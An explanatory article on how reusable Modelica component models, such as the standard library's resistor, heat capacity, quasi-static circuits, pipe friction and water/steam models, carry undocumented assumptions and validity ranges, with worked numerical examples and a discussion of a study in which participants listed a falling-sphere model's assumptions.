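# Validity ranges and hidden assumptions of reusable component models

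## What a reusable component model is and what makes it valid

A component model is a reusable set of equations for one physical part, such as a resistor, a pipe or a heat capacity, with connectors for joining it to other parts. Engineers build simulations of vehicles, buildings and power stations by connecting component models, roughly as they would assemble the hardware, and many of the models come from libraries that other people wrote. Each model describes its part only under certain conditions, which are often undocumented. A simulation can finish and produce smooth curves even when one of its components is operating far outside those conditions.

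Many such libraries use Modelica, a free modelling language in development since 1996. The Modelica Association, a non-profit organisation in Sweden, maintains the language and released its current version, 3.7, in May 2026.

### From components to one equation system

A Modelica model looks to its user like a schematic, with icons for the components and lines between their connectors. The Modelica Association's *Modelica Language Specification* (2026) explains that each component contains either another schematic or, at the bottom level, a set of equations. The language has no direct way to write partial differential equations, which describe variation in space as well as time. A component therefore usually has a single temperature or pressure for the whole part, and a modeler who wants the temperature to vary along a pipe has to divide the pipe into segments.

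A Modelica equation has no fixed direction of calculation, unlike a line of ordinary program code, which computes an output from inputs. The equation relates its variables, and according to the Modelica Association's *Chapter 8 Equations*, once all but one of them are known, the last one follows. So the resistor equation v = R·i gives the voltage v in a circuit that fixes the current i, and the current in a circuit that fixes the voltage. The library author writes the equation once, without knowing which variable it will be used to calculate.

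Connectors carry two main kinds of variable. Potential variables, such as voltage or temperature, become equal where connectors meet. Flow variables, such as electric current or heat flow, sum to zero there, with flow into a component counted as positive. Coïc's *What's inside a connector?* compares the flow rule to Kirchhoff's current law for circuits, extended to heat, fluids and mechanical force. Both rules simplify reality slightly. The user guide hosted by the software company Altair derives them from the balance equations of a small volume at the joint, in the limit where that volume shrinks to zero. A line on the schematic therefore represents a joint that stores no heat and has no resistance of its own.

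Before anything runs, the tool merges all of this. It copies out the equations of every component, replaces each line on the schematic with the matching equalities and sums, and ends up with one system of differential and algebraic equations for the whole machine. Modelica users call this step flattening. Take a source of constant voltage V that charges a capacitor C through a resistor R. With a voltage and a current at every pin, the flattened circuit has about twenty equations. Most of them only equate two quantities, and after the tool has eliminated those, two are left:

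V = R·i + u

C·du/dt = i

Here u is the voltage across the capacitor. The tool solves the first equation for i and substitutes it into the second to get du/dt = (V − u)/(R·C). A numerical solver starts from a given value of u and steps this equation forward in time. With V = 10 volts, R = 1,000 ohms and C = 0.001 farads, u rises from zero to 6.3 volts in the first second.

Real models can have more than a hundred thousand equations. Solving them in raw form would be slow and unreliable, according to the Modelica Association's *Appendix B Modelica DAE Representation*, so tools first rearrange the system symbolically and differentiate some of its equations. The specification does not prescribe a numerical method. It requires only that the result satisfy the equations as well as possible, not that it match the behavior of a physical resistor.

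The Modelica Standard Library is the free collection of components that the Modelica Association publishes alongside the language. It covers electrical, magnetic, mechanical, fluid and thermal parts as well as control blocks. The Association's *Release of Modelica Standard Library Version 4.1.0* (2025) announced the current version, 4.1.0, on 23 May. In June 2026, the Association's *impact libraries* still listed it as the latest release, along with more than a hundred libraries by users, for subjects from greenhouses to motorcycles.

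### When v = R·i is true of a real resistor

The library's resistor is a very simple component. Its documentation page, OpenModelica's *Resistor*, describes an "ideal linear electrical resistor" that obeys i·R = v, where R may be positive, zero or negative. No plain physical resistor has negative resistance. The equation relates current to voltage in the model, and whether a given piece of hardware obeys it is a separate question.

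A real resistor warms up as current flows through it, and its resistance changes with temperature. The library component has a second equation for this:

R_actual = R·(1 + α·(T − T_ref))

R is the resistance at the reference temperature T_ref, which is 27 °C unless the user changes it, and α is the change in resistance per degree. The default value of α is zero, so if the user sets only the resistance, the modelled resistance stays constant however hot the real resistor becomes. Leaving out or simplifying a physical effect is called an *idealisation*. The user can remove this one by giving α a nonzero value. The component also leaves out the small inductance of the connecting leads and never burns out, and it has no parameter to change either of these.

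The error from leaving out temperature depends on the part and its operating temperature. Copper has an α of about 0.004 per degree, so a copper winding that measures 100 ohms at 27 °C has about 120 ohms at 77 °C. A current of 0.1 ampere then produces about 12 volts across the real winding but 10 volts in the simulation. For a precision resistor with an α of 0.00005 per degree, the error at 77 °C would be only a quarter of a percent.

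A component's *operating regime* is the set of conditions in which it is used, such as temperature, frequency, pressure or speed. Temperature is also an *influencing factor* here, meaning a condition that the model does not control but that affects how well it matches reality. The *tolerance* is the largest difference between model and reality that is acceptable for a given use. If the user of the copper winding can accept an error of 5 percent of the calculated voltage, the temperature may differ from the reference by up to 12.5 degrees in either direction. The interval from 14.5 to 39.5 °C is then the model's *validity range* for that use. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the range for the same winding and equation is only 2.5 degrees either side of the reference.

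The *property of interest* is the quantity for which a model's result is meant to match reality. It has to be specified because a model can be right about one quantity and wrong about another. For example, if a 50-ohm resistor has leads with an inductance of 10 nanohenries and carries a signal at 100 megahertz, the inductance raises the ratio of voltage to current by less than 1 percent. It also shifts the voltage about 7 degrees ahead of the current, where v = R·i predicts no shift. An engineer who wants the size of the voltage can use the ideal resistor here, but one who is designing a circuit that depends on timing probably cannot.

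### Verification, calibration and validation

When people say a model "works", they may mean that the computer solves the model's equations correctly, that its results fit some measurements, or that it matches reality well enough for a purpose.

*Verification* concerns whether the model is solved correctly. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) defines it as ensuring that the computer program and its implementation are correct. *Validating Behavioral Models for Reuse* (Malak and Paredis) points out that this is comparatively easy in a language like Modelica, because what the engineer types is nearly identical to the mathematics on paper. But errors still get through. The August 2026 newsletter of the Modelica Association (2026) includes release notes for the open-source tool OpenModelica, which list a fix for a bug "causing completely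 wrong results". Version 4.1.0 of the Standard Library fixed 26 bugs, and the Modelica Association warned users that their simulation results might change. An engineer can look for such errors without any hardware, for instance by solving a small circuit by hand or running the model in a second tool.

*Calibration* is the choice of parameter values. The Modelica Association's *Chapter 4 Classes, Predefined Types, and Declarations* defines a parameter as a quantity that stays fixed while simulated time advances, like R in the resistor. Engineers take its value from a data sheet or adjust it until the model's output fits measurements. A value that fits well can still be wrong under other conditions. If someone measures the copper winding at 77 °C, the best value for R is 120 ohms, and the model reproduces those measurements perfectly, but the same value is 20 percent too high at 27 °C. The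 fitted value includes the effect of temperature, which the equation leaves out, so it is accurate only near the temperature of the measurement.

*Validation* means checking a model against the real part for a particular purpose. Sargent's definition requires that a model, within its domain of applicability, have "a satisfactory range of accuracy" for its intended application. Conceptual validation involves judging whether the model's theories and assumptions are reasonable for the purpose, such as whether it can ignore temperature in a winding that will run at 77 °C. Operational validation involves comparing the model's output with the system's behaviour over the whole domain of intended use. The winding model with R fixed at 120 ohms passes verification and fits its calibration data, but it fails validation for any purpose that includes a cold start and requires a tolerance of 5 percent.

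In engineering design, a model usually cannot be compared with the machine it represents, because the machine does not exist yet and the simulation is meant to avoid the cost of building it. Malak and Paredis suggest using a "referent" instead, meaning established theory together with data from similar systems. For example, an engineer might have strength measurements from test specimens of a metal and reason from them to a new part with a different surface finish. The reliability of that reasoning is limited by how well the engineer understands the differences between the specimens and the part.

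If a model fails to match the hardware in a single test, it is invalid for the domain that includes those test conditions. Sargent notes that successful tests under many conditions still don't guarantee that a model is valid everywhere else in the domain. Malak and Paredis similarly draw on Karl Popper's philosophy of science to argue that an engineer can refute a model's validity for a use but can never finally prove it. Engineers therefore have to decide when to stop testing based on their judgement and budget.

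### Why reuse reopens the question

By these definitions, "valid" is an incomplete description of a model. Sargent writes that a model can be valid under some experimental conditions but not others, and that a model built to answer several questions needs a separate check for each. Malak and Paredis say validation is about adequacy and "not correctness", since every model differs from observation somewhere. A model can be good enough for choosing between rough concepts early in a project but not for settling the final dimensions.

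They illustrate this with a model that predicts the position of a moving body on the assumption that its velocity never changes:

x(t) = x₀ + v₀·t

Taken literally, the assumption almost never holds, because real bodies nearly always accelerate a little. The developer means that acceleration should be small, and Malak and Paredis propose stating how small as an upper bound, a_max. Users cannot work out this limit from the model alone, because acceleration does not appear in its equation. They also need a time span to calculate accuracy from the bound. If acceleration never exceeds a_max, the predicted position after time t is wrong by at most ½·a_max·t². With a bound of 0.1 metres per second squared, a user can rely on the model to predict position to within a metre for about 4.5 seconds, or to within ten centimetres for about 1.4 seconds.

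A component model's validity has to be judged again each time it is reused, because its equations stay the same while the new user brings a different operating regime and tolerance, and perhaps a different property of interest. This judgment requires knowledge from both the developer, who knows which effects the equations leave out, and the user, who knows the machine, the conditions it will meet and how much error is acceptable. Malak and Paredis observe that the developer and user may work at different times and have no contact.

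The usual advice on validation fits reusable components poorly. Sargent recommends building each model for a specific purpose, setting the required accuracy before development or very early in it, and keeping the model as simple as that accuracy allows. The developer of a library resistor cannot do this because the component has no single purpose. The developer can list uses that seem safe, but Malak and Paredis object that such a list also rules out sound uses the developer never thought of. They propose that the developer publish the size of the model's error within stated bounds and let the user, who bears the consequences, decide whether the model is valid for a particular use. Later researchers developed a related idea into the *validity frame*, a record of the conditions in which a model is valid for stated properties and tolerances. Malak and Paredis seem right to leave the decision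 to the user, but their proposal requires a lot of work from the developer, who must determine which conditions matter and then measure errors across a range of them.

Little of this information comes with a typical component. Modelica authors can write some limits into a model as *assertions*, conditions that the simulator checks as it runs. The front page of the Modelica Association's *Modelica Standard Library* (2025) reports tests with tools from different vendors, which is evidence about verification. It also states that use is "completely at your own risk". This is ordinary wording for free software, but here the user does have to do the validation.

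The modeler may no longer be the one who picks the components. One product in the Modelica Association newsletter has an AI assistant that selects and connects components from a plain-language description, and OpenModelica now has an experimental interface through which AI agents can write, change and run models. The documentation page for the resistor, whose first version dates from 1998, gives its equations and default values but no tolerance, frequency limit or power rating, so a person or AI agent placing the resistor in a circuit has to find those elsewhere.

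## Assumptions inside Modelica Standard Library components

An assumption in a library component can appear in an equation, a default parameter value, the documentation text or an assertion. Some assumptions appear in none of these places. Only an assertion produces a message during simulation, and a user who connects icons on a schematic may never open the documentation or the source code.

### The resistor

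The library's resistor combines v = R·i with a linear temperature dependence. Its temperature coefficient α is zero by default, so the modelled resistance stays constant unless the user changes α. Catalogue resistors have coefficients from 1 to 7,000 parts per million per degree, according to the Modelica Association's description of a closely related component. With these coefficients, a 50-degree temperature change alters a real part's resistance by 0.005 to 35 percent.

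Entering the right α is not enough to correct this, because the law also uses the resistor's actual temperature. The component has an optional heat port, a connector through which heat can flow to thermal components, but the port is off by default and the resistor then stays at a fixed temperature T. In the parameter list from the software company Wolfram, T defaults to the reference temperature, so the resistance stays at R whatever the value of α. OpenModelica's documentation instead lists a default of 20 °C for T and a reference temperature of 27 °C, probably because the page prints the default from a more general model that the resistor inherits from. A reader who relied on that page would expect a copper winding with R = 100 ohms to start at about 97 ohms.

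To model a resistor that heats itself, the user has to enable the heat port and connect it to a model of the cooling. Suppose the 100-ohm copper winding carries 0.1 ampere, and air at 27 °C removes 0.024 watts for each degree the winding is above the air temperature. The winding produces 1 watt of heat at first. As it warms, its resistance rises, which increases the heat, until it settles at 77 °C with 120 ohms and 1.2 watts. With the port disabled, the component calculates a constant loss of 1 watt, which doesn't warm anything in the simulation.

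The component allows a negative resistance R, which engineers sometimes use to represent an active circuit near one operating point. However, a component with −100 ohms and a current of 0.1 ampere feeds 1 watt into the circuit indefinitely, with no energy source. A user who types the minus sign by mistake gets no warning from the component's assertion, which only catches temperatures where the linear law would bring the resistance to zero or reverse its sign. Casella quotes this assertion in *Inconsistent behaviour of asserts when using the NF*.

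The library does not document that the resistor has no lead inductance and never burns out, although the component calculates the power it loses. These idealisations also affect users who never place a resistor themselves, because other library components contain this one. Wolfram lists 35 of them, including batteries, motors and transformers.

### One temperature for a whole body

The lumped heat capacity is the library's component for a body that stores heat, such as a motor housing or a block of metal. Its equation is

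C·dT/dt = Q

where Q is the heat flowing in, in watts, and C is the heat needed to warm the body by one degree. Wolfram's *HeatCapacitor* gives two assumptions in its text: the whole volume has one uniform temperature, and C does not depend on temperature. Neither appears as an assertion in the source code of release 3.1, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Modelica.Thermal.HeatTransfer.Components* reproduces. The text is not entirely reliable either. In that release it gives the default starting temperature as 25 °C, while the code a few lines further down sets 20 °C.

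The component treats the heat capacity C as constant. Its documentation lists values for common materials at 20 °C, but steel's heat capacity is roughly 50% higher at 500 °C. Because the component already calculates the temperature T, an author could easily add an assertion that warns above some limit. The right limit would depend on the material and how much error the user can tolerate.

Uniform temperature is harder to check. Heat leaving a body has to travel through the material to the surface and then from the surface into the surrounding air or water. If the journey through the material is much the easier of the two, the inside keeps pace with the surface and one temperature is enough. The Biot number compares them:

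Bi = h·Lc/k

Here h is the heat transfer coefficient, the heat flow through each square metre of surface per degree of difference between the surface and the fluid. Lc is a characteristic length, often the body's volume divided by its surface area, and k is the material's thermal conductivity. *Theory for the Thermal Capacitor and Thermal Mass Components*, from the competing simulation package COMSOL, notes that engineers usually accept the lumped model when Bi is below 0.1. It also suggests using the Biot number to decide how many temperatures a body needs. The Modelica page for the heat capacity does not mention the Biot number. The 0.1 limit is a rule of thumb, and a user with a tight tolerance might need a lower one.

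A steel ball with a radius of 1 centimetre has a characteristic length Lc of 3.3 millimetres, a third of the radius, and a thermal conductivity k of about 50 W/(m·K). In still air, where the heat transfer coefficient h is around 10 W/(m²·K), the Biot number Bi is about 0.0007. If an engineer quenches the ball in fast-moving water, h may be 10,000 W/(m²·K), which raises Bi to about 0.67, nearly seven times the usual limit of 0.1. Both cases use the same component, and its only parameter, the heat capacity C, is about 15 J/K in each.

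Suppose the ball starts at 100 °C and its surroundings are at 20 °C. In air, the ball takes about 20 minutes to lose 63 percent of the temperature difference, and its centre is never more than about a tenth of a degree warmer than its surface, so the component is an excellent model. In the water, the component is at 73 °C after half a second, while the heat equation for a solid sphere with the same material values gives 62 °C at the surface and 98 °C at the centre. After two seconds, the component is at 35 °C, which is colder than any part of the ball, since the surface is at 37 °C and the centre is at 58 °C.

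For this ball, Bi reaches 0.1 when h is 1,500. Michigan Tech's *Typical values of the convection heat transfer coefficient* lists values up to 250 for gases, even with a fan, and from 50 to 1,000 for liquids in natural convection. The lumped model is acceptable in all of these cases. Pumped liquids range from 100 to 20,000, so some are within the limit and others are far above it. Boiling and condensation start at 2,500, so the lumped model fails for both.

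The highest acceptable h also depends on the material's conductivity, which can hardly be inferred from C. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's page lists a conductivity of 45 for ordinary steel and 15 for the stainless grade V2A. Changing the ball to V2A raises C by less than a fifth but lowers the highest acceptable h from about 1,350 to 450. The component's documentation also lists a heat capacity for wood, but a wooden ball of the same size exceeds a Biot number of 0.1 even in still air.

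No assertion inside the heat capacity could calculate the Biot number, because the component has no variable for h, Lc or k. Its connector carries only a temperature and a heat flow. The value of h belongs to the neighbouring component, which for cooling by air or water is usually the library's convection element:

Q = Gc·(T_solid − T_fluid)

The convection element has no separate variable for the heat transfer coefficient h, so the user supplies Gc, which is h multiplied by the surface area. Wolfram's *Convection* gives several formulas for h, including one for a flat plate that holds only if two dimensionless numbers describing the fluid and its flow stay within given limits. The element has no variables for those numbers, so the limits are stated only in the text.

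Another formula on that page, for machines cooled by moving air, is h = 7.8·v^0.78, where v is the air speed in metres per second. The page calls it a "very rough approximation" and gives a separate value of 12 for still air. The formula gives less than this still-air value at speeds below about 1.7 metres per second. A user who connects a fan's air speed to it gets no cooling when the fan stops, although a real machine would still lose heat.

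### Quasi-static circuits

Mains voltage in Europe completes 50 cycles a second, and a simulator that follows every cycle needs many small time steps. The library's quasi-static electrical components avoid this by tracking only the wave's size and timing. OpenModelica's *Introduction to phasors* shows how one complex number, called a phasor, represents a purely sinusoidal voltage. The phasor's magnitude is the voltage's effective value, and its angle gives the wave's position in the cycle.

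The quasi-static resistor obeys i·R = v, like the ordinary one, but v and i are complex, and representing them this way assumes a sine wave. OpenModelica's *Modelica.Electrical.QuasiStatic.SinglePhase.Basic.Resistor* gives no range for frequency or rate of change. A Modelica tool will reject a direct connection between a pin with complex variables and an ordinary one, but within a quasi-static circuit, no assertion in the resistor checks whether the real voltage would be close to a steady sine wave.

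The approximation has more effect on a coil. The voltage across an ordinary coil is L·di/dt, where L is its inductance. The quasi-static version replaces the derivative with a multiplication, giving j·ω·L·i, where ω is 2π times the frequency and j is the square root of −1. When a coil of 0.1 henries and 1 ohm is switched on to a 230-volt, 50-hertz supply, the quasi-static model goes straight to a steady current with peaks of 10.3 amperes. If the switch closes as the voltage passes through zero, the real current reaches almost 20 amperes in the first half-cycle, and the excess takes a few tenths of a second to die away. An engineer choosing a fuse has to account for this surge, though it can be ignored when calculating the day's electricity use.

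"Quasi-static" also has two meanings within the library. It refers to phasors in models of alternating-current induction machines, but in models of direct-current machines it means setting di/dt to zero, according to OpenModelica's *Modelica.Electrical.Machines.BasicMachines.QuasiStaticDCMachines*. The name could easily lead a user to expect the wrong approximation.

Using phasors can also require leaving out other effects. A transformer's iron core saturates at high current, so further current magnetises it less and less. A sinusoidal voltage then produces a distorted current, which one phasor cannot describe. The library's quasi-static magnetic components leave out saturation because, according to their user's guide (reproduced by OpenModelica), "linearity is strictly assumed". Users who need to include saturation can estimate its effect by running an ordinary simulation and reading the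 result from a special sensor.

A smaller problem is that the resistor models have different default reference temperatures, 20 °C for the quasi-static resistor in Wolfram's parameter list and 27 °C for the ordinary one. If a user enters the same 100-ohm copper winding in both, keeps the defaults and sets the winding's temperature to 77 °C, the resistance is 122.8 ohms in the quasi-static model and 120 ohms in the ordinary one.

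### Pipes and friction

The library's static pipe stores no mass or energy, according to the Modelica Association's *Modelica.Fluid.Pipes.StaticPipe*. Its outlet therefore warms up as soon as hot water enters, whereas the far end of a real 10-metre pipe with water flowing at 1 metre per second warms up ten seconds later. The page says the component is intended for simple connections between devices that do have storage, such as tanks, but gives no maximum length or rate of change. It warns about solving the model, because connecting several static pipes directly generally leads to nonlinear systems of equations, but has no similar warning about accuracy.

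Friction against the wall makes the pressure fall along a pipe. For a pipe of length L and diameter D, the pressure drop is

Δp = λ·(L/D)·ρ·v·|v|/2

where ρ is the fluid's density, v its speed and λ a friction factor. The value of λ depends on the Reynolds number, Re = v·D·ρ/μ, where μ is the viscosity. At low Re the fluid moves in smooth layers, which engineers call laminar flow, and λ is 64/Re. Above about 4,000 the flow is turbulent and λ falls much more slowly. It also depends on the roughness of the wall.

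The laminar friction factor, λ = 64/Re, causes a division by zero when the flow stops. Wolfram's *WallFriction* explains that the library therefore uses λ·Re², which equals 64·Re in laminar flow and goes smoothly to zero. The library's detailed friction model covers laminar flow, turbulent flow and the transition between them.

Other pressure-loss functions cover only part of this range. The Modelica Association's *Modelica.Fluid.Dissipation.Utilities.SharedDocumentation.PressureLoss.StraightPipe* tells users not to apply the laminar function above a Reynolds number of 2,000 "even though it could be used for that". Water flowing at 1 metre per second through 10 metres of 2-centimetre pipe has a Reynolds number of about 20,000. The laminar formula gives a pressure drop of 800 pascals, while the same page's formula for turbulent flow in a smooth pipe gives about 6,650.

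Similarly, a component for purely turbulent pipe flow is valid only for large Reynolds numbers, according to the Modelica Association's *Modelica.Fluid.Pipes.BaseClasses.FlowModels*, which recommends it for models that never leave the turbulent range. The simulator can calculate the Reynolds number, but only as an optional diagnostic for plotting, so users have to request it and check the plot. In a variant that takes a nominal pressure drop and flow rate, the pipe's diameter and roughness have no effect on the results.

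Some fluid assumptions are much easier to find because the flow models list them as parameters under the heading "Assumptions". There the user chooses whether the fluid may flow backwards and whether its momentum can change over time. Another option replaces the calculated density and viscosity with constant nominal values to speed up the simulation. Water is about a third as viscous at 80 °C as at 20 °C, so a nominal value chosen for a cold start can make the Reynolds number wrong by a factor of about three once the system is hot.

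Roughness is a constant parameter, and the model has no variable for the pipe's age or condition. The values in Wolfram's friction guide are 0.025 millimetres for new, smooth steel and 1 millimetre for heavy rust. In a 5-centimetre pipe at a Reynolds number of 100,000, that change multiplies the friction by about 2.4. If a user enters the value for new steel, the model calculates the same pressure drop for a new pipe as for one that has been rusting for decades.

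The friction guide does give an error for one of its limits. The equations are for incompressible flow, but they also work for gases up to about 0.6 times the speed of sound, with a maximum error of about 3 percent in the friction factor λ. This is close to a full validity range, but a user interested in outlet pressure would still have to work out the resulting error in the pressure. The guide also restricts the model to steady or slowly changing flow, without giving a number for "slowly", because friction under strong acceleration depends on how quickly the flow varies.

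### Water and steam

Fluid components get density, viscosity and other properties from Modelica.Media, the library's collection of substance models. Its model of water and steam follows the formulation that the International Association for the Properties of Water and Steam adopted for industrial use in 1997. The formulation divides combinations of temperature and pressure into five regions, each with its own equation. For liquid water and ordinary steam, the equation gives the Gibbs energy, whose derivatives give other properties. For instance, the derivative with respect to pressure is the volume of one kilogram.

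Tummescheit gives the range of validity of the water model in *Modelica.Media.Water.IF97_Utilities.BaseIF97* as 0 to 800 °C at pressures below 100 megapascals (about a thousand times atmospheric pressure) and 800 to 2,000 °C below 10 megapascals. Tummescheit refers readers to the published standard for the accuracy within that range.

The limits also appear in the code. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Modelica Media Water IF97 Utilities BaseIF97 Basic* reproduces the steam function from release 3.2. Its assertions require a temperature between 0 and 800 °C and a pressure no higher than 100 megapascals. The pressure must also be above that of the triple point, where ice, liquid and vapour can exist together. If a boiler simulation calls this function at 850 °C, the assertion message includes both the temperature and the limit. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Modelica.Media.Water.WaterIF97_base*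 shows that the interface for fluid models has a standard record for validity limits. The interface also has a flag for models that must never receive a mixture of liquid and vapour.

These assertions check the outer limits of the formulation but not the borders between its regions. Water at 27 °C and 50 megapascals is a liquid, but those values pass every assertion in the steam function. Other functions normally choose the right region first, and Tummescheit advises users to call the low-level functions only in exceptional cases. The assertions also cannot detect a fluid other than water. Seawater is nearly 3 percent denser than fresh water, but a model of a seawater cooling system would run without a message as long as temperature and pressure stayed in range.

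The water model is better documented than the resistor partly because water has the same properties for every user, and an international body has measured them and published the limits of its equations. The resistor component represents any resistor, from a precision part to a copper winding, and these have no common temperature limit that the library could document.

### Which assumptions a simulator could test

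The table sorts the main assumptions by where the library records them and whether the simulation has a variable to test them with.

| Component | Assumption | Where the library records it | Variable available for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and steam | Temperature and pressure within published limits | Text and assertions | Temperature and pressure |
| Pipe friction | Gas slower than 0.6 times the speed of sound | Text | Flow speed, with the speed of sound from the fluid model |
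| Turbulent pipe flow | Large Reynolds number | Text | Reynolds number, if the user requests it |
| Heat capacity | C does not change with temperature | Text | Temperature |
| Resistor | Resistance does not change with temperature | Default values | Temperature, but fixed unless the heat port is on |
| Resistor | Part never burns out | Nowhere | Power loss, but no rating to compare it with |
| Resistor | Leads have no inductance | Nowhere | None |
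| Quasi-static magnetic parts | Iron does not saturate | Text | Magnetic flux, but no limit to compare it with |
| Quasi-static circuits | Voltages and currents are steady sine waves | Type of variable and text | None for the missing transient |
| Pipe friction | Flow changes slowly | Text, without a number | Rate of change of flow |
| Heat capacity | One temperature throughout the body | Text | None, since h, Lc and k are all missing |

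*Numeric limits on modelled variables* are the easiest to turn into assertions, because each needs one line of code and a defensible number. For pipe friction, handbooks contain such numbers and the library's documentation already includes several of them, so adding these checks would take little research. For resistor burnout, the user would have to supply the number through a new parameter.

*Omitted effects with no variable* cannot be tested directly. An ordinary resistor has no variable for the inductance of its leads, so an assertion has nothing to compare. An author could add a parameter for the largest inductance the user expects and have the component warn when the resulting voltage exceeds, say, 1 percent of R·i. But the author has to think of the effect first, and by then including it in the equations might be almost as easy.

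*Timescale assumptions* are difficult to check from inside a simulation because the simplified equations omit the dynamics that would reveal an error. A quasi-static model of the coil can never produce the surge of current, and its results look equally smooth whether or not the approximation is good. For many of these components, the library also has a version that includes the missing dynamics. The static pipe has a dynamic counterpart, and the quasi-static direct-current machines are interchangeable with ordinary ones. A user can therefore compare both versions on a short, demanding part of the simulation, though this requires setting up a second model.

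*Assumptions about neighbours* depend on information that no single component has. To calculate the Biot number, the simulator would need the body's size and conductivity from one component and the heat transfer coefficient h from another, but the connector between them carries none of these values. The user can calculate it by hand when assembling the model, but needs to repeat the calculation whenever the cooling changes, even if the heat capacity stays the same.

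## Why lists of assumptions come out incomplete

Two of the resistor's assumptions appear nowhere in the library, and anyone trying to list what is missing can include only the assumptions they think of. In *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability*, Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan (2005) tested how many assumptions capable people could find in a very simple model.

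### The falling-body contest

The model describes a perfectly smooth sphere of diameter d and mass m falling through a fluid of uniform density ρ. If the speed v is positive downwards, its equation of motion is

(m + m_f/2)·dv/dt = (m − m_f)·g − c_d·(π·d²/4)·ρ·v·|v|/2

Here m_f is the mass of fluid that the sphere displaces. It is subtracted from m on the right because of buoyancy, and half of it appears on the left because the sphere has to accelerate some of the surrounding fluid as well as itself. The last term is drag, whose coefficient c_d depends on the Reynolds number. The model approximates c_d with a five-piece formula based on experiments.

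Nine students and faculty members had two weeks to list situations where someone might reuse this model but it would no longer be valid, with a small prize for the longest list. The rules excluded errors from the numerical method, and the organisers gave "the mass of the falling body remains constant over time" as an example answer. They merged the entries, discussed them with the contestants and others, and removed duplicates. This left 29 validation constraints, conditions that must hold for the model to be valid.

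In the contest described in King (2009), *On the Role of Assertions for Conceptual Modeling*, the best contestant found 21 of the constraints, or 72 percent, and the next two found 19 and 16. The average contestant found fewer than half. Everyone missed several constraints that others had listed.

### Which constraints need checking more than once

Nineteen of the 29 constraints are *invariant*, meaning they concern properties that stay the same during the fall. For example, the sphere is smooth and keeps its mass, the fluid has constant density, and the Earth does not rotate. If the developer guarantees that such a property never changes, the user only has to check it once, at the start.

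Three constraints are *dynamic* because they depend on the sphere's speed, so they need rechecking whenever it changes. The speed must stay well below the speed of sound and the speed of light, and the Reynolds number must stay between 0.01 and 10 million.

The other seven are *inter-object* constraints, which concern relations between the sphere, the fluid and the Earth. The sphere must not dissolve in the fluid or heat it, it must be much lighter than the Earth, and it must not bounce when it lands. Another constraint rules out interactions with any other object, so a user who connects the model to more components has to specify the new interactions. Any left unspecified are assumed not to occur. Spiegel and colleagues give no general rule for how often to check these constraints. The masses need to be compared only once, but whether gravity counts as constant depends on the sphere's height,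 since gravity is 1 percent weaker at about 32 kilometres.

Checks that follow these rules literally can miss a real problem or give a pointless warning. Constant fluid density is in the invariant class, but air is about 1.75 times as dense at sea level as at 5.5 kilometres, and checking the air around the sphere at the moment of release would not reveal this. A sphere released from rest starts with a Reynolds number of zero, below the lower limit of 0.01. A steel ball 2 centimetres wide passes that limit in less than a microsecond, so a literal check would give a pointless warning at the start of every run.

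### A golf ball and a cannonball

Spiegel and colleagues worked through two cases of reuse. The first is a golf ball dropped from a height, whose dimples violate the smoothness constraint. The dimples make the flow next to the surface turbulent at a Reynolds number of about 40,000 instead of 400,000, which reduces the drag. The user therefore needs a new drag function but can keep the rest of the equation.

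For a golf ball falling through air, the smooth-sphere model uses a drag coefficient of 0.5 and predicts a final speed of about 32 metres per second. A dimpled ball's coefficient is closer to 0.25 at such speeds, which gives about 45 metres per second.

A cannonball fired at 800 metres per second requires more rebuilding. It travels at over twice the speed of sound, so the drag function must also depend on the ratio of the ball's speed to the speed of sound, or at least approximate the drag from shock waves. The ball also moves horizontally, so the user has to split the equation into two dimensions. Air density has to vary with altitude too. Gunners in the First World War discovered that aiming above the supposed best angle increased a shell's range, because the thinner air higher up slowed it less.

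Spiegel and colleagues write that the other constraints do not change, which seems too optimistic. Their list includes constant fluid pressure and constant fluid temperature, and both assumptions fail when a cannonball climbs through several kilometres of air. It also includes the assumption that the Earth does not rotate. For a one-minute flight over 18 kilometres at middle latitudes, the rotation moves the landing point by roughly 50 metres. Even the people who compiled the list apparently overlooked some of its entries when they used it.

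### What the contest can and cannot establish

This was a small, informal contest about one model. The paper's text gives the number of contestants as nine, but its acknowledgements list ten. The scores depend on how finely the organisers divided the list of assumptions. For instance, they listed constant density, pressure, temperature and viscosity as four separate entries, and combining these would change the percentages.

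Spiegel and colleagues do not claim the list is complete, and if it isn't, the winner found less than 72 percent of all the constraints. The overlap between contestants' lists could give a rough estimate of how many constraints they all missed. If two people independently list 20 constraints each and have 16 in common, each has found 80 percent of the other's list, which suggests a total of about 25. The true total is probably higher, because some constraints are hard for everyone to think of.

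One objection is that many of the constraints are far-fetched. The list requires the sphere to be large enough for quantum uncertainty not to matter and light enough not to bend space-time noticeably. Spiegel and colleagues reply that particle physicists and the engineers of GPS satellites routinely deal with such effects, and that what seems far-fetched in science today will be routine tomorrow. This doesn't much help someone simulating a ball in air. More practically, they later suggest that a library state once that quantum uncertainty, Brownian motion and relativity do not apply to any of its components. Users could then concentrate on constraints that ordinary uses break, such as smoothness.

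King borrows the term "load-bearing" from a planning method developed at the research organisation RAND. An assumption is load-bearing if the result would change significantly without it, so the term is useful for setting priorities. For the falling golf ball, the assumption about smoothness is load-bearing, but the one about the Earth's rotation is not.

A list can also include a constraint but word it badly. The entry on quantum uncertainty requires the sphere to be much wider than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which is true of even a single atom.

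### Why developers do not write their assumptions down

Developers can be unaware that they have made an assumption until they have to explain the model to a newcomer, as Overstreet, Nance and Balci report from experience in *Issues in Enhancing Model Reuse*. People who work in the same field also save time by not stating what they all take for granted. A developer's own list may therefore leave out the assumptions that an outsider most needs to know.

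Software engineers have run into the same problem. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995), in *Architectural Mismatch*, describe building a design tool from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two communication mechanisms. All four had worked in other projects, and their source code was available. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but the first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years. Even a minimal version took about three minutes to start.

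Almost all the trouble came from conflicting assumptions. Three of the packages were each designed to run the program's main loop. The database was designed for tools that worked independently, so it treated cooperation between two tools as a conflict and blocked one of them. Garlan and colleagues sort such assumptions into four groups, covering the components, the connections between them, the overall structure and the order of construction. They describe the packages' creators as "neither lazy, stupid, nor malicious", a phrase that Spiegel and colleagues later applied to their contestants. Programmers had a convention for stating what a routine requires of its inputs, but no comparable convention for stating many of their assumptions about the surrounding system.

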